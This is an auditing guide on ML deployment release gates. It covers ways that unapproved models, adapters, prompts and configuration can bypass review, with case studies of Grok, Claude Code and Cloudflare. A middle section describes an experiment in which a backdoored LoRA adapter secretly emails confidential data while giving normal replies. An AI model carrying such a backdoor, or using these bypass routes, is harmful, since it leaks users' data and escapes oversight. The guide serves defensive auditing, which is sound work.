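A single gate in the pipeline can't cover all these paths. In graph theory, a separator is a set of nodes that together block every path from one group of nodes to another, as *Functional target controllability of networks* (2019) explains. The bank's gates need to form a separator between the actors and the serving system. The auditor can test this by deleting all the gates from the map and checking whether any path still leads from an actor to the serving system.

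The bank could keep the present gate and add gates on links 5, 7, 9 and 10, for a total of five. Four gates are enough if they are on the links that lead directly into the serving system, which are 4, 6, 8 and 10. Three gates on links would be too few, because no two of the approved route, the engineer's path, the prompt editor's path and the on-call engineer's direct path share a link, so each needs its own gate. A single check inside the serving system could replace all four gates if it covered everything the system takes in.

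For larger maps, *Functional target controllability of networks* shows that a computer can efficiently find a smallest separator as close as possible to the starting nodes, here the actors. The bank would usually do better to put its gates close to production instead. Suppose it puts a gate on link 5, between the engineer and model storage, and a colleague later gives a scheduled job permission to write to the same storage. The job can then reach production without passing a gate. A gate on link 6, between storage and serving, would have covered the job from the start.

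An ordinary graph cannot show that a step needs two people. If the emergency override needs approval from both a manager and the on-call engineer, arrows from each of them make it look as if either could use it alone. An AND/OR graph can show that both are required, but it may be harder to analyze. *MaxSAT Evaluation 2019* (2019), which uses such graphs to study industrial control systems, notes that finding the minimum-weight set of nodes to cut is NP-complete, so it can become very slow as the graph grows.

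The auditor can avoid most of this difficulty. Checking whether a particular set of gates works is quick even on an AND/OR graph. The auditor can also safely start with the ordinary graph, because treating "both people" as "either person" can add false paths but can't hide real ones. The auditor then has to check only the remaining paths for two-person steps.

### How maps go wrong

A map copied from the release policy is misleading because the policy describes only the approved route. In the bank's example, such a map would contain only links 1 to 4, so deleting the gate would leave no path to the serving system and the bank would pass the test. If a map shows no on-call staff or service accounts, passing the test is a reason to doubt that the map is complete.

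A map can also be accurate for one cluster or region and wrong for the rest. AWS's *Working with CloudTrail event history* describes a default record of management events that covers one region and the past 90 days. AWS's guidance on S3 notes that a log set up for a single region has the same geographical limit. If the bank serves customers from London and Dublin, a search in London could miss a change made in Dublin. The auditor should list every region and cluster that serves customers before assuming they all work the same way.

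Old endpoints are easy to miss because they may no longer appear in the current pipeline. The bank might have moved to a new serving system last year but left the old one running for customers who never updated their app. An endpoint that customers still use will appear in network traffic records, and it usually costs enough to show up in cloud bills. Any endpoint missing from the map needs to be assigned an owner and traced backwards.

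Permissions can also change within weeks of an audit. In *Privilege Risk Evolution for Non-Human Identities*, Parisel (2026) gives the example of a service account that currently has only a "Reader" role but has repeatedly moved through "Contributor" and "Owner". An audit would rate the account low-risk while it is a Reader, but Parisel argues that it should have the risk score of an owner. Parisel also found patterns of escalation that recurred across 18 observation windows in one large organization's Azure system, though these data do not show how common the pattern is elsewhere.

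An auditor testing a whole quarter should record the highest permission each service account held during that quarter, with dates, because a permission that lasted only one afternoon could have been enough to replace a model.

The bank can keep the map current by storing it as a list of links, each with its evidence and the date somebody last confirmed it. A program can update the permission links every day, rerun the graph test, and alert the gate's owner when a new actor can reach the serving system. AWS (2025) offers daily monitoring of internal access to selected S3 buckets and two of its database services, which could supply some of these links. Someone has to add each new bucket to the selection, and a separate program has to collect the settings of the running servers.

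A person needs to revisit the interviews and on-call instructions, perhaps every quarter and after any incident. A new endpoint, supplier or coding agent should prompt an update straight away. A link that nobody has confirmed recently should stay on the map, marked as unconfirmed, until someone shows that the path has closed.

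## Manual uploads and direct access to the serving system

In the bank's map, an engineer could copy a model file into storage, and an on-call engineer could change the live model through the serving system's management interface. Both actions put different weights into service without passing the release gate. Creating a model from an unapproved file, moving an alias or loading an adapter by hand can do the same. Most of these routes are ordinary product features, and the product's documentation usually covers the settings that enable or disable them.

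### Approval status in a registry

An approval status keeps unapproved model versions from being deployed only if some program enforces it. In Amazon SageMaker, AWS's platform for training and serving models, each version in the registry can have the status "PendingManualApproval", "Approved" or "Rejected". According to AWS's *Update the Approval Status of a Model*, changing the status to "Approved" starts a deployment in projects built from SageMaker's templates. Teams that built their pipelines another way have to connect the status to deployment themselves.

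In a template project, changing a model version from "Approved" to "Rejected" also triggers a release, because the pipeline then deploys the latest version that is still approved. That version might be months old, and the bank may never have tested it with the current prompt. An auditor who finds releases by searching for new approvals would miss this one.

As with the Databricks tag, a person or program can set the approval status without checking any evaluation. AWS's *CreateModelPackage* shows that a caller can even set it when first registering a version. *Actions, resources, and condition keys for Amazon SageMaker* lists a permission condition that can limit who registers a version as "Approved". The auditor should check whether the bank uses this condition and which roles can change the status later. CloudTrail, AWS's activity log, records these changes as calls to CreateModelPackage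 or UpdateModelPackage. The usual fix is to let only the gate's role set "Approved".

Some registries enforce approval in one interface but not in another. GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, maintains an open-source model registry. A code change titled *added condition to stop approving from API* added a backend check to stop anyone from using the API to approve the deployment of an unapproved model. This suggests the API had previously allowed it, so an auditor should test the API as well as the web pages.

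### Creating a model straight from storage

A SageMaker user can also skip the registry. According to AWS's *CreateModel*, deploying a model takes three requests, which define the model, choose the servers and start the endpoint. The first request describes a container, the package of software that will run the model. AWS's *ContainerDefinition* lists optional fields for the name of a registry package and the path of a file in S3, Amazon's storage service. If the caller gives a path, SageMaker downloads the weights from there.

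AWS requires a versioned package to have the status "Approved" before anyone can deploy it from the registry. A file path has no status, and neither does a package registered outside a model group, which AWS calls "unversioned". An engineer can therefore deploy the same weights, or different ones, by specifying their file path, even when the approval rule works as documented.

The bank can't close this route with a permission that checks approval. AWS's conditions for the CreateModel request cover tags, network settings and access to certain restricted models, but not approval status or storage location. The bank could require a tag such as "gate-passed", but the caller would write that tag.

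The usual fix is to let only a deployment service make the three requests, after it looks up the gate record. SageMaker reads the file using a role that the caller names, so the bank can add a second barrier by limiting callers to a role that can read only the bucket of approved files. A path to any other bucket will then fail. This doesn't cover weights packed inside the container image, so the bank also has to control who can add images.

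CloudTrail records the CreateModel call, and AWS's read-only *describe_model* request returns the storage path of an existing model's file. An auditor can list the live endpoints and trace each one to its model. If nine of the bank's 12 live models came from approved packages and three from file paths, the auditor needs a gate record for the exact file used by each of those three.

Automated checks may be much easier to pass. The cloud security tool Prowler has a check called *sagemaker models registry in use*, which passes if the registry has at least one group containing at least one approved package. The bank would pass with one approved model and 11 created from file paths. AWS also describes a central table that records the stage and approval status of models across accounts, including models from outside SageMaker. This table is useful to the auditor, but it could omit a model deployed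 by path if nobody registered it.

A company can separate duties by letting one team train models in one AWS account and another team deploy them from a second. AWS's *Deploy a Model from the Registry* includes sample code for this arrangement, but the sample gives the deploying account more access than it needs. That account can perform any S3 action on the model bucket, including overwriting files, and can update registry entries. If the bank copied the sample unchanged, its deployment team could replace a model and approve the replacement. The auditor should read the bank's actual policies before concluding that the two accounts separate duties.

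### Aliases and overwritten files

An approved version can also change after the gate has passed it. Suppose the gate passes version 3 of the bank's reply model on Monday. On Thursday an engineer fixes a fault in the model file and saves it under the same name. The registry still shows version 3 as approved. On Friday the bank adds three servers to the five already running to handle heavy traffic. The new servers download Thursday's file, while the old ones still have Monday's in memory. If the servers share the traffic equally, 37.5% of requests go to a model that the gate never tested, though every server reports running version 3.

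An engineer could release an untested model version by moving the "production" alias to it. Container image tags can also be moved from one image to another. SageMaker accepts an image by tag or by digest, which identifies one exact image. The auditor should check whether the serving configuration uses an alias or tag that can be moved, and who can move it.

A cryptographic hash exposes both kinds of change. SHA-256, for example, turns a file of any size into a 64-character string. The same file always gives the same string, and changing even one bit gives a different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash.

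The gate should save the hash of each file it tests in the gate record, and each server should log the hash of the file it loads. If the two hashes match, the server loaded the tested file, whatever its name. If they differ, the auditor can compare the server's hash with those of the other registered versions. A match suggests that someone moved the alias, while no match suggests that someone overwrote the file.

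The comparison fails if the person who replaces the file can also edit the hash in the gate record, so the bank should keep that record where people with write access to model files can't change it. Compressing the same weights again can also cause a false alarm, because archives often contain timestamps, which change the archive's hash. Hashing the extracted weight files avoids this.

A SageMaker registry entry has an optional field beside the model's path for an ETag, a code that S3 assigns to a stored file and that can serve as a fingerprint. *S3ModelDataSource* has similar optional fields for a model file and its manifest. An entry can therefore name a path without tying it to particular file contents. An ETag is also a poor substitute for the gate's own hash, because S3 computes it differently for files uploaded in several parts, as large models usually are.

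Overwriting a file leaves a write event in the storage log, if that logging is on. Moving an alias should leave an event in the registry's log. The usual way to prevent overwriting is to use storage that blocks changes to existing files, or to include the file's hash in its path and have the server check the hash when it loads the file. For aliases, the bank can put a fixed version in the serving configuration or let only the gate move the name "production".

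### Triton's control modes

In Triton, the model control mode determines when a changed file takes effect. The auditor can read the mode in the server's start-up command.

| Mode | What can change while the server runs | Where an auditor can see the change |
|---|---|---|
| NONE (default) | Nothing; changed files wait for the next start | Storage log, then the server's start-up log |
| POLL | Models, versions, configuration and label files | Storage log, the server's console log and its list of models |
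| EXPLICIT | Any model that a caller asks it to load or unload | The server's response to each request and its list of models |

In Triton's POLL mode, an engineer may be able to release a new model version just by adding a folder for it, without changing the old version or its approval. NVIDIA notes that a change in the available versions may change which one Triton serves by default, depending on the model's version policy.

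However, the model in the folder may not be the one customers are getting. If Triton fails to load a replacement, it continues to serve the old model, so an auditor who hashed the new file would have the hash of a model that no customer had used. A reload in the log also doesn't prove that the weights changed. Some text editors create a temporary file when an engineer edits a model's configuration, and Triton may treat that file as a change and reload the whole model.

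In EXPLICIT mode, a load request can include a new model configuration, so the configuration in use may differ from the one on disk. The auditor therefore needs a log of load requests as well as a copy of the model folder, and should check that the log identifies who sent each request.

NVIDIA's *Secure Deployment Considerations* recommends Triton's NONE model control mode unless the operator needs updates while the server runs, and warns that such updates can lead to arbitrary code execution. Some of Triton's backends, which run particular kinds of model, execute code from the model folder with whatever access their process has, so write access to the folder may give someone control of more than the model. The usual fix is to select NONE, restrict who can write to the folder and release each new version by restarting the servers through the deployment service.

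### Loading adapters while vLLM runs

vLLM accepts adapters at runtime only if an operator has set the variable VLLM_ALLOW_RUNTIME_LORA_UPDATING to true. The auditor should read this variable on every live server. If it is on, the next thing to check is which plugins the server loads.

According to vLLM's *LoRA Resolver Plugins*, the standard installation includes a plugin that fetches adapters from a local folder. Once a request makes the server load an adapter this way, the adapter stays available for later requests.

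The variable VLLM_PLUGINS selects which plugins vLLM loads. If it is unset, vLLM loads every available plugin. It loads none only if the variable is set to an empty value, so an auditor who finds it unset should not conclude that the server has no plugins. The auditor also needs to check the write permissions of the folder named in VLLM_LORA_RESOLVER_CACHE_DIR.

Loading an extra adapter doesn't necessarily change what the bank's customers get, because each request specifies which model or adapter to use. The new adapter affects customers once the bank's application starts naming it in requests. But replacing an adapter under its existing name takes effect without any change to the application.

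vLLM lists the models and adapters that a server offers, and for each adapter the list includes the location of its weights. The location helps an auditor only if each version has its own path. The list also won't show that somebody loaded an approved adapter incorrectly. For some models an operator can mix adapters that use two different file layouts and must declare the layout of each one. vLLM doesn't verify the declaration, and a wrong one produces garbage answers with no error at loading. The gate record should therefore include the loading options as well as the adapter's hash.

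Runtime adapter loading appears in the logs as a request to load or unload an adapter, or as a first request for an adapter that a plugin then loads. The usual fix is to turn off runtime loading and list the approved adapters in the start-up command.

### Red Hat's adapter experiment

On 2 September 2026, Red Hat, which sells software for running AI models, described adapters as an "unmonitored path" for untrusted weights to enter production. Its article reproduced an experiment from Kaplan's *The Mole in the Model* (2026). The experiment used a small open model with about 500 million parameters and an adapter trained to leak confidential drug research.

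The adapter was a 35 MB file with 8.8 million trainable parameters, or 1.75% of the model. Training it took 270 examples and about six minutes on one consumer graphics card. 130 of the examples taught the leak, and the other 140 taught normal behaviour, including sending legitimate emails. Red Hat loaded the adapter into a running vLLM server, tested it and unloaded it.

The article reports results for four prompts. Without the adapter, the model leaked nothing. With the adapter, it handled an ordinary email and a public question normally. On both prompts containing confidential drug data, however, it sent the data to an outside address and gave the user a normal-looking reply. The data were invented, and the email tool only wrote to a local file.

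Four prompts on a small model show that the attack can work but not how reliably. Red Hat also wrote that the variable allowing runtime loading "isn't unusual to find" in production configurations but gave no count, and its article recommends the company's own products as the solution. The article's point about the loading path is stronger because the path depends on vLLM's settings, not on how well this adapter worked.

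Ordinary monitoring might not reveal such an adapter after it goes live. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, also found that a small share of poisoned training examples could put a hidden trigger into an adapter for a classifier built on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, while normal accuracy stayed the same. If such an adapter skipped the bank's gate, stable accuracy in production would be weak evidence that it was safe.

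Red Hat's further claim that nobody can find such triggers by scanning the adapter file seems too strong. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* reports 97% accuracy using only weight statistics, on 400 clean and 100 poisoned adapters for one base model. The false positive rate was below 2%, which could still mean almost 20 false alarms per 1,000 clean adapters. The bank could add a similar scan to its gate, but it would miss any adapters that bypass the gate.

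Red Hat reported that loading the adapter changed no file on disk and left no audit entry beyond a standard success response. Checking the server's list of adapters every five minutes could miss one that somebody loaded and removed within two minutes. The bank needs to log each load request with the caller's identity and the adapter's hash.

Red Hat recommends loading approved adapters at start-up, pinning each one to its hash, and blocking the variable that allows runtime loading. One way to block it is admission control, in which the platform refuses to start a server that has a forbidden setting. The article's sample command labels an adapter "digest-pinned", but its path ends in a version number rather than a hash. Somebody could overwrite the files at that path, so the program that puts the adapter there has to check the hash.

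### Access to management interfaces

A server's management interface often shares an address with the interface that answers customers' requests, so a program that only needs to get answers from a model may also be able to load models.

Triton accepts requests over HTTP and gRPC, and both are on by default. Each protocol has its own option for restricting management requests to callers who know a secret value. If the bank restricts only HTTP, a caller may still be able to load a model over gRPC, so the auditor should check both options in the command that started the server. Callers share the secret, so it can't identify who used it. To record individual users, the bank needs a gateway in front of the server.

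vLLM can require an API key, but vLLM warns operators not to rely on the key alone. It protects only addresses that start with certain prefixes, and many other sensitive functions on the same server require no key. The requests for loading adapters have a protected prefix, but so do ordinary requests for answers. If runtime loading is on, an application that has the key for ordinary requests may therefore also be able to load an adapter. The bank can prevent this by having its gateway reject loading requests from the application and by blocking all other routes to the server.

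Development functions are a simpler case because they do not belong in production. vLLM makes several of them available only when VLLM_SERVER_DEV_MODE is set to 1. One of them can run arbitrary methods inside the engine, and the documentation calls it "extremely dangerous". An auditor who finds this mode enabled on a production server should ask the bank to turn it off, even if the logs show no misuse.

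### Why teams keep these paths

Engineers may want direct access for debugging, because some faults appear only on the live server and it is frustrating to wait hours for a pipeline to test a one-line fix. They could debug without experimenting on customers if the bank copied a sample of requests to a separate server, let them load anything they like there and discarded the answers.

Engineers also bypass the pipeline because model files are large. A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 140 GB. Copying it over a one-gigabit-per-second connection takes about 19 minutes, so a pipeline that makes four copies in a row adds more than an hour. An engineer who puts the file directly into the serving folder avoids most of that delay. A better pipeline would test the file where it is and pass only its hash from step to step.

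Frequent retraining adds to the pressure to bypass the release gate. According to vLLM, some reinforcement learning systems commonly replace adapters under the same name, updating them continuously while they answer requests. That makes sense in a training system, but if the answers go to the bank's customers, every update is a release, and a three-day evaluation can't keep up. The bank would need to run a short automatic test on each update, or train a separate copy and release a version once a day.

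Runtime loading is most useful to a team with many adapters for one base model. If the bank had 200 adapters of 35 MB each, they would take up 7 GB, compared with 28,000 GB for 200 full copies of the 140 GB model. If the server loaded adapters only at start-up, the bank would have to restart the model whenever a team added one. Avoiding these restarts is a good reason to load adapters while the server runs, but the bank can still test each one first.

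### Removing, gating or logging a path

The bank can remove each path, put a gate on it, or leave it open and log its use. Removal is the easiest for an auditor to verify, because they can check the setting or permission that closes the path, but it reduces flexibility. If the bank runs Triton in NONE mode on eight servers and restarts them one at a time for each release, it loses an eighth of its capacity during each restart. That is probably acceptable for weekly releases but annoying for hourly ones.

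A gate makes more sense when the team needs the path regularly. The bank could run Triton in EXPLICIT mode and let only the deployment service send load requests. Before each request, the service would find the gate record and compare the file's hash with the approved one. The same design could work for vLLM adapters, but the environment would also have to be isolated and fully trusted, as vLLM requires. If the bank can't meet that condition, it should load adapters at start-up.

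Logging alone doesn't stop a bad model, so the damage depends on how quickly someone reads the log and acts. Suppose the reply model writes 1,200 drafts an hour. If staff review the log once a day, an unchecked model could write up to 28,800 drafts before anyone notices. An alert that leads someone to stop the model within five minutes would limit that to 100. Even 100 could be too many if the drafts contain other customers' account details.

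Logging is enough for a test server whose answers never reach customers. It can also work temporarily while the bank builds a gate, if the bank sets an end date and makes someone responsible for every alert. Anyone who can use the path shouldn't be able to delete its log.

The bank could sensibly remove overwriting and vLLM's development functions, and gate model creation and movement of the "production" alias. The choice for runtime loading in Triton and vLLM depends on how often the models and adapters change. The bank should check every day that the settings of its running servers match its choices. According to Red Hat, the runtime loading variable can reach production when teams copy or promote a development configuration without review, so a copied file could reopen a path that the bank closed months earlier.

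## Feature flags, prompts and other configuration-only changes

Configuration-only changes alter prompts, settings, filters or routing but leave code and weights as they were. Even if nobody at the bank could put an unapproved file on a server, an engineer could still switch on an untested model already there, and other employees could rewrite the prompt, loosen a filter or lower the model's default reasoning effort. These changes often take effect within seconds, and the people who make them may not think of them as releases.

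### Deploying a model before customers see it

A feature flag is a setting that a running program checks to decide whether to use code or a model that is already deployed. Suppose the bank installs version 4 of its reply model beside version 3 on 1 March and leaves the flag "use-v4" off. The application checks the flag on each request and, while it is off, calls version 3. On 20 April a product manager turns the flag on in an administration console, and customers start getting drafts from version 4.

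If the gate runs when the deployment service installs a model, it tested version 4 fifty days before any customer used it. That test used the prompt and filters of 1 March, and the bank may have edited the prompt six times since. Version 4 has a genuine gate record, but nobody has tested the combination of model, prompt and filters that customers now get. The bank needs a check when somebody turns on the flag, even if it keeps the one at installation.

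Many teams use flags to separate deploying code from turning it on. *Feature Toggles (aka Feature Flags)* (Hodgson, 2017), a standard guide for software teams, describes "release toggles" that let a team ship unfinished and untested code to production and leave it switched off. An auditor should therefore expect to find untested code on production servers, and should check who can turn it on and what has to happen first.

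A flag can also be on for some people and off for others. The bank might turn on version 4 for employees, a random 1% of customers or everyone with a premium account, so the auditor needs the rule that selects users and its history. Some systems also let a cookie or header override a flag for a single request. Hodgson warns that curious or malicious users could then change flags themselves, and suggests signing the overrides cryptographically. Without a signature, a customer might reach version 4 while the console shows it as off.

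Hodgson recommends keeping flag settings in source control where possible, so that flag changes go through the same pipeline as code changes. This works for a flag that turns on a new model once, but it is too slow for a switch that operators need to flip within seconds when a server is overloaded.

### Ten flags and 1,024 combinations

Ten independent on/off flags have 1,024 (2¹⁰) possible combinations. Running the bank's three-day evaluation on each in turn would take 3,072 days, more than eight years, and an eleventh flag would double that.

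Hodgson points out that teams do not need to test every combination of flags, because most flags do not affect each other and most releases change only one. He recommends testing the current production settings with the new flags on, then with them off in case the team has to turn them back off. Many teams also test with every flag on. Fowler (2010), in *Feature Flag*, says it is usually enough to test release flags in two combinations, the one planned for the next release and the one with all flags on.

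Their advice is for ordinary software and is less safe for prompts. If three flags each add a sentence to the system prompt, the model receives all three together. "Keep answers under 100 words" and "quote the relevant clause in full" may each work well alone but conflict when both flags are on.

Ten flags form 45 pairs, each with four possible on/off settings, and the bank can cover all of these with six tests. In the first test, all ten flags are off. In the other five, each flag is on in a different set of three tests. There are exactly ten such sets, one for each flag. These six tests can still miss a fault that needs three particular flags at once.

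The gate record should list the flag settings used in each test, because a result is weak evidence about a combination that nobody tested. Deleting three old flags from the ten cuts the number of possible combinations from 1,024 to 128. Some teams give each flag an expiry date, and Hodgson mentions "time bombs" that make a test fail if a flag is still present after that date.

### Traffic splits and silent trials

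A traffic split sends a share of requests to one model and the rest to another. Raising a new model's share from 5% to 100% exposes twenty times as many customers to it, but may only require changing one number in a routing file.

It is sensible to release a change to a small share of traffic first. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends running the offline tests, then showing a new prompt to 5–10% of traffic behind a flag and watching it for 24 to 48 hours. How much the bank would learn in that time depends on its traffic. If its model writes 1,200 drafts an hour, a 5% share gives 1,440 drafts in a day. A fault that affects one draft in 1,000 would have about a 24% chance of not appearing in one day, and about a 6% chance of not appearing in two. The gate should therefore check how many drafts the new version has produced, as well as how long it has run, before it allows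 a larger share.

In a silent trial, often called shadow mode, the bank sends a copy of each request to a new model and stores the model's drafts without showing them to anyone. Under the bank's scope table, this is internal use, which needs only a short evaluation. One edit to a routing rule may then be enough to make the model live, at which point the model needs the evaluation for a customer release.

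A month of silent running tests the model's speed and stability, and the team can compare the stored drafts with the old model's. It doesn't show how customers would react, because they never receive the drafts. If the model can use tools, such as one that sends email, the team also has to disable or simulate those tools during the trial, so the model doesn't send a real email until after the switch.

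Routing can also give a model harder work. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), in October 2025 the company updated GPT-5 Instant, a faster model, to handle ChatGPT conversations that showed signs of acute distress, and began sending it some that had previously gone to slower reasoning models. OpenAI wrote that the updated model did just as well on such questions. A gate for a routing change has to test whether the new model does as well as the old one on the rerouted conversations, since a good average score on ordinary questions would be weak evidence of how it responds to a person in distress.

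### Thresholds and default effort

Suppose the bank's filter scores each draft from 0 to 1 for the risk that it reveals another customer's details, and blocks any draft that scores 0.5 or more. In a test set with 40 drafts that do reveal such details, it catches 36. If an employee who is tired of false alarms raises the threshold to 0.8, the filter catches only 24. Missed leaks rise from 4 to 16, though neither the reply model nor the filter model has changed.

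If the bank retrains the filter model and the new version gives lower scores, the filter also becomes looser, even though the threshold is still 0.5. The gate should measure missed leaks and false alarms again whenever the threshold or the scoring model changes.

Default reasoning effort determines how long a model works on a question unless the user chooses otherwise. On 10 January 2026, OpenAI lowered two of ChatGPT's thinking-time settings, Standard and Light, because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. The update also lowered a third, Extended, by mistake, and OpenAI restored it on 4 February. A release gate might catch such a mistake without running an evaluation, by comparing the settings that changed with those named in the change request.

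### Grok's prompt

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes Grok, a chatbot that also replies to posts on his social network X. In February 2025, users noticed a new line in Grok's system prompt, an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Nolan (2025), in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, quotes the explanation of Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder. He said that an employee had thought the change would help and had made it without asking anyone at the company for confirmation. xAI reverted it after users pointed it out.

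An xAI employee changed the live prompt, and users were the first to object. Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should, because xAI let users see the prompt. That is a reasonable defence of how xAI found the problem, but it doesn't address how one employee could make the change alone.

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, somebody changed the prompt of the Grok bot on X, and the bot began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in answer to unrelated questions. In a statement that VentureBeat reproduced, xAI said that the change was unauthorized, directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and circumvented the company's code review process for prompt changes. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) also reports that the review process was circumvented.

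xAI did not explain how the person got around the review, and the right repair depends on that. The person might have had an administrator's right to skip the review, or might have edited the live prompt directly. Grok told one user that a "rogue employee" had done it, but a chatbot's reply is no evidence of what happened inside the company.

xAI announced that it would publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that employees could not change a prompt without review, and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock. Of these repairs, only the added checks could close the path. The other two help people notice a bad prompt after its release.

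In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that a few days earlier xAI had updated Grok's public instructions to tell it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims.

xAI blamed something else. Its statement, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), described an update to "an upstream code path" at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, which brought a set of old instructions back into use. The update was live for 16 hours. The developer Simon Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, noticed that one of the lines xAI blamed did not appear in the history of its published prompts. He urged the company to update the public copy automatically with each deployment, since the manual process clearly wasn't adequate.

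xAI's July statement does not establish whether the update went through review, so nobody outside can tell whether this was a second bypass or a gate failure. It does expose a weakness in any gate that watches only a prompt file. Programs usually assemble a prompt from several pieces, and a code change can add an old piece while the main file stays the same. The bank should record the finished prompt at the moment the application sends it to the model, leaving out the customer's own text, and compare it with the version that passed the gate.

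Outsiders can rarely make even the partial check they made on Grok. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that xAI and Anthropic published system prompts, while OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not for their frontier systems. Anthropic's published prompts left out the descriptions of the model's tools.

### Three changes to Claude Code

The Claude Code changes of spring 2026 differ from the Grok changes because Anthropic reviewed and tested all of them. They were live for 4 to 34 days.

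| Change | Live in 2026 | Days | What Anthropic's checks had found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | 4 March to 7 April | 34 | Slightly lower intelligence, much shorter delays |
| Old reasoning cleared from idle sessions, with a bug that kept clearing it | 26 March to 10 April | 15 | Nothing wrong in code reviews or tests |
| Length limits added to the system prompt | 16 to 20 April | 4 | No regressions in several weeks of testing |

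The prompt line told the model to keep text between tool calls to 25 words, and final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic found the 3% drop described earlier by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of evaluations. The drop appeared for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The release gate had therefore been too narrow to catch it. If new weights had to pass the broader set, the gate for this prompt change was also weaker than the gate for weights, but Anthropic did not say whether that was required.

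A broader set of tests also has to be large enough to detect a small drop in accuracy. Suppose the bank tests two prompts on separate samples of 500 questions, and both prompts get 80% right in the long run. Their scores would typically differ by about 2.5 points by chance alone, so a real three-point drop could easily be mistaken for noise. With 2,000 questions per prompt, the typical difference falls to about 1.3 points. Using the same questions for both prompts usually reduces the difference due to chance further.

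An average can also hide a serious fault. If 5% of the bank's letters are complaints, and a new prompt cuts the share of good replies to complaints from 90% to 50%, the overall score falls by only two points. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) gives early evidence from several model versions that tests aimed at particular risks find regressions that overall scores miss. *CASPER* (2026) proposes a method for choosing which groups of related test cases, or slices, to run first after a given change, which would reduce the resources needed for such testing.

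Anthropic's staff had trouble reproducing the caching bug because their version of the product had a slightly different combination of flags from the one customers used. An internal experiment with message queues interfered with their attempts, and a separate change to how the program displayed reasoning hid the bug in most command-line sessions. Anthropic now wants more of its employees to use the exact public build.

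The changes also overlapped, and each affected a different part of the traffic on a different schedule. The complaints therefore suggested a broad, inconsistent decline and were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. A dated log of which users each setting affected would help an auditor match complaints to causes.

The bank should test a default as though every customer will keep it, even though customers can change it. After Anthropic lowered its default effort level, it added start-up notices and a visible effort selector, yet most users stayed on medium.

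Anthropic now runs a broad suite of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and it has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review and audit. It also restricts instructions written for one model to that model. For any change that could reduce intelligence, it promised a broader test suite, a gradual rollout and a "soak period" to observe the change before releasing it more widely.

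Somebody still has to decide which changes could reduce intelligence. Anthropic intended the caching change only to improve efficiency, so a reviewer who judged it by its purpose might have decided that the new rule did not apply.

### The Cloudflare outage of 18 November 2025

Cloudflare carries web traffic between its customers' sites and their visitors. Its Bot Management product uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from a program, and customers use the scores to block bots. The model reads a "feature file", which lists the traits it uses to make each prediction. A query on a database cluster produced a new feature file every five minutes, and Cloudflare sent each one to its whole network so that the model could keep up with new kinds of bot.

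According to Cloudflare (2025), the problem began at 11:05 UTC with a change to database permissions. The query used to build the feature file selected a table's columns by table name without specifying the database. Once its account could see a second database, the query also returned columns from there, which filled the feature file with duplicates.

The software that read the file had reserved memory for 200 features and normally used about 60. It crashed when it received a file with more than 200, and visitors got error pages. Cloudflare also says the file doubled in size, which would give only about 120 features, so the published figures do not fully explain how it passed the limit.

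The first errors on customer traffic appeared at 11:28. Engineers were updating the database cluster gradually, and the query, which ran every five minutes, produced a bad file only when it ran on an updated part. So the network kept failing and recovering, and the team at first suspected an attack. At 14:24 the engineers stopped the production of new files and then distributed an older one. By 14:30 most traffic was flowing normally.

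Customers on an older version of Cloudflare's software saw no errors, but the model gave all their requests a score of zero. Those who blocked bots by score would have turned away real visitors, even though they had not changed their thresholds.

Cloudflare released software much more cautiously than configuration. According to its *Code Orange* (2025), each software version went first to employees' traffic and then to growing percentages of customers, starting with those on the free plan. The system could reverse a bad release automatically. Configuration changes skipped these stages and reached 90% of servers within seconds. Updating the database gradually gave no protection either, because a bad file from any updated part of the cluster went everywhere.

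As far as these accounts show, nobody broke a rule, because Cloudflare had never applied its staged releases to configuration. It has since decided that it should have, and by that standard the feature file bypassed staged release. On 5 December, another configuration change disrupted 28% of the applications behind Cloudflare's network for about 25 minutes.

### Snapstone

Cloudflare's main fix is Snapstone, an internal system that packages a configuration change and releases it gradually. It monitors the network's health at each stage and automatically reverses the change if something goes wrong. Teams can use it for data files like the one that failed in November, or for control flags like the one involved in the December incident. Cloudflare first identified its high-risk kinds of configuration, and can add others when a risk review or incident reveals them.

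Cloudflare also changed its servers to keep the last good configuration when they can't read a new file, an approach it calls "fail stale". If a server has no old configuration, Bot Management lets traffic through. Either outcome is much better than an outage, but, as with Triton, a server that keeps its old configuration may be using something older than the latest approved version.

Cloudflare expects that Snapstone would now catch the November fault after it had affected only a small percentage of traffic, which seems plausible because the fault crashed servers. A copy of Snapstone that monitored only errors and delays would be less useful to the bank. Anthropic's length limits shortened answers without causing crashes, so such a system might have let them through at every stage. The bank would also have to measure answer quality, such as by tracking how often employees reject or rewrite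 a draft.

### The cost of gating every setting

Engineers may object that a full gate on every setting would halt work. The largest companies make a great many changes. @Scale's *Reliably Changing Configuration @ Scale* describes Configerator, a tool that Meta's engineers use to update more than a million servers within seconds. Over 99% of the company's thousands of services depend on it, and at peak times it handles several sets of changes per second. Meta has another system for its mobile apps, and *MobileConfig* (Guo, Demetriou and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers often use it to make thousands of live changes a day.

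If a company makes 2,000 changes a day and a person spends ten minutes reviewing each, the reviews take 333 hours a day, or the full-time work of about 42 people. The reviewers would probably start approving changes without reading them, while impatient engineers looked for a way around the queue. The objection is therefore valid against requiring full evaluations and human approval for every change.

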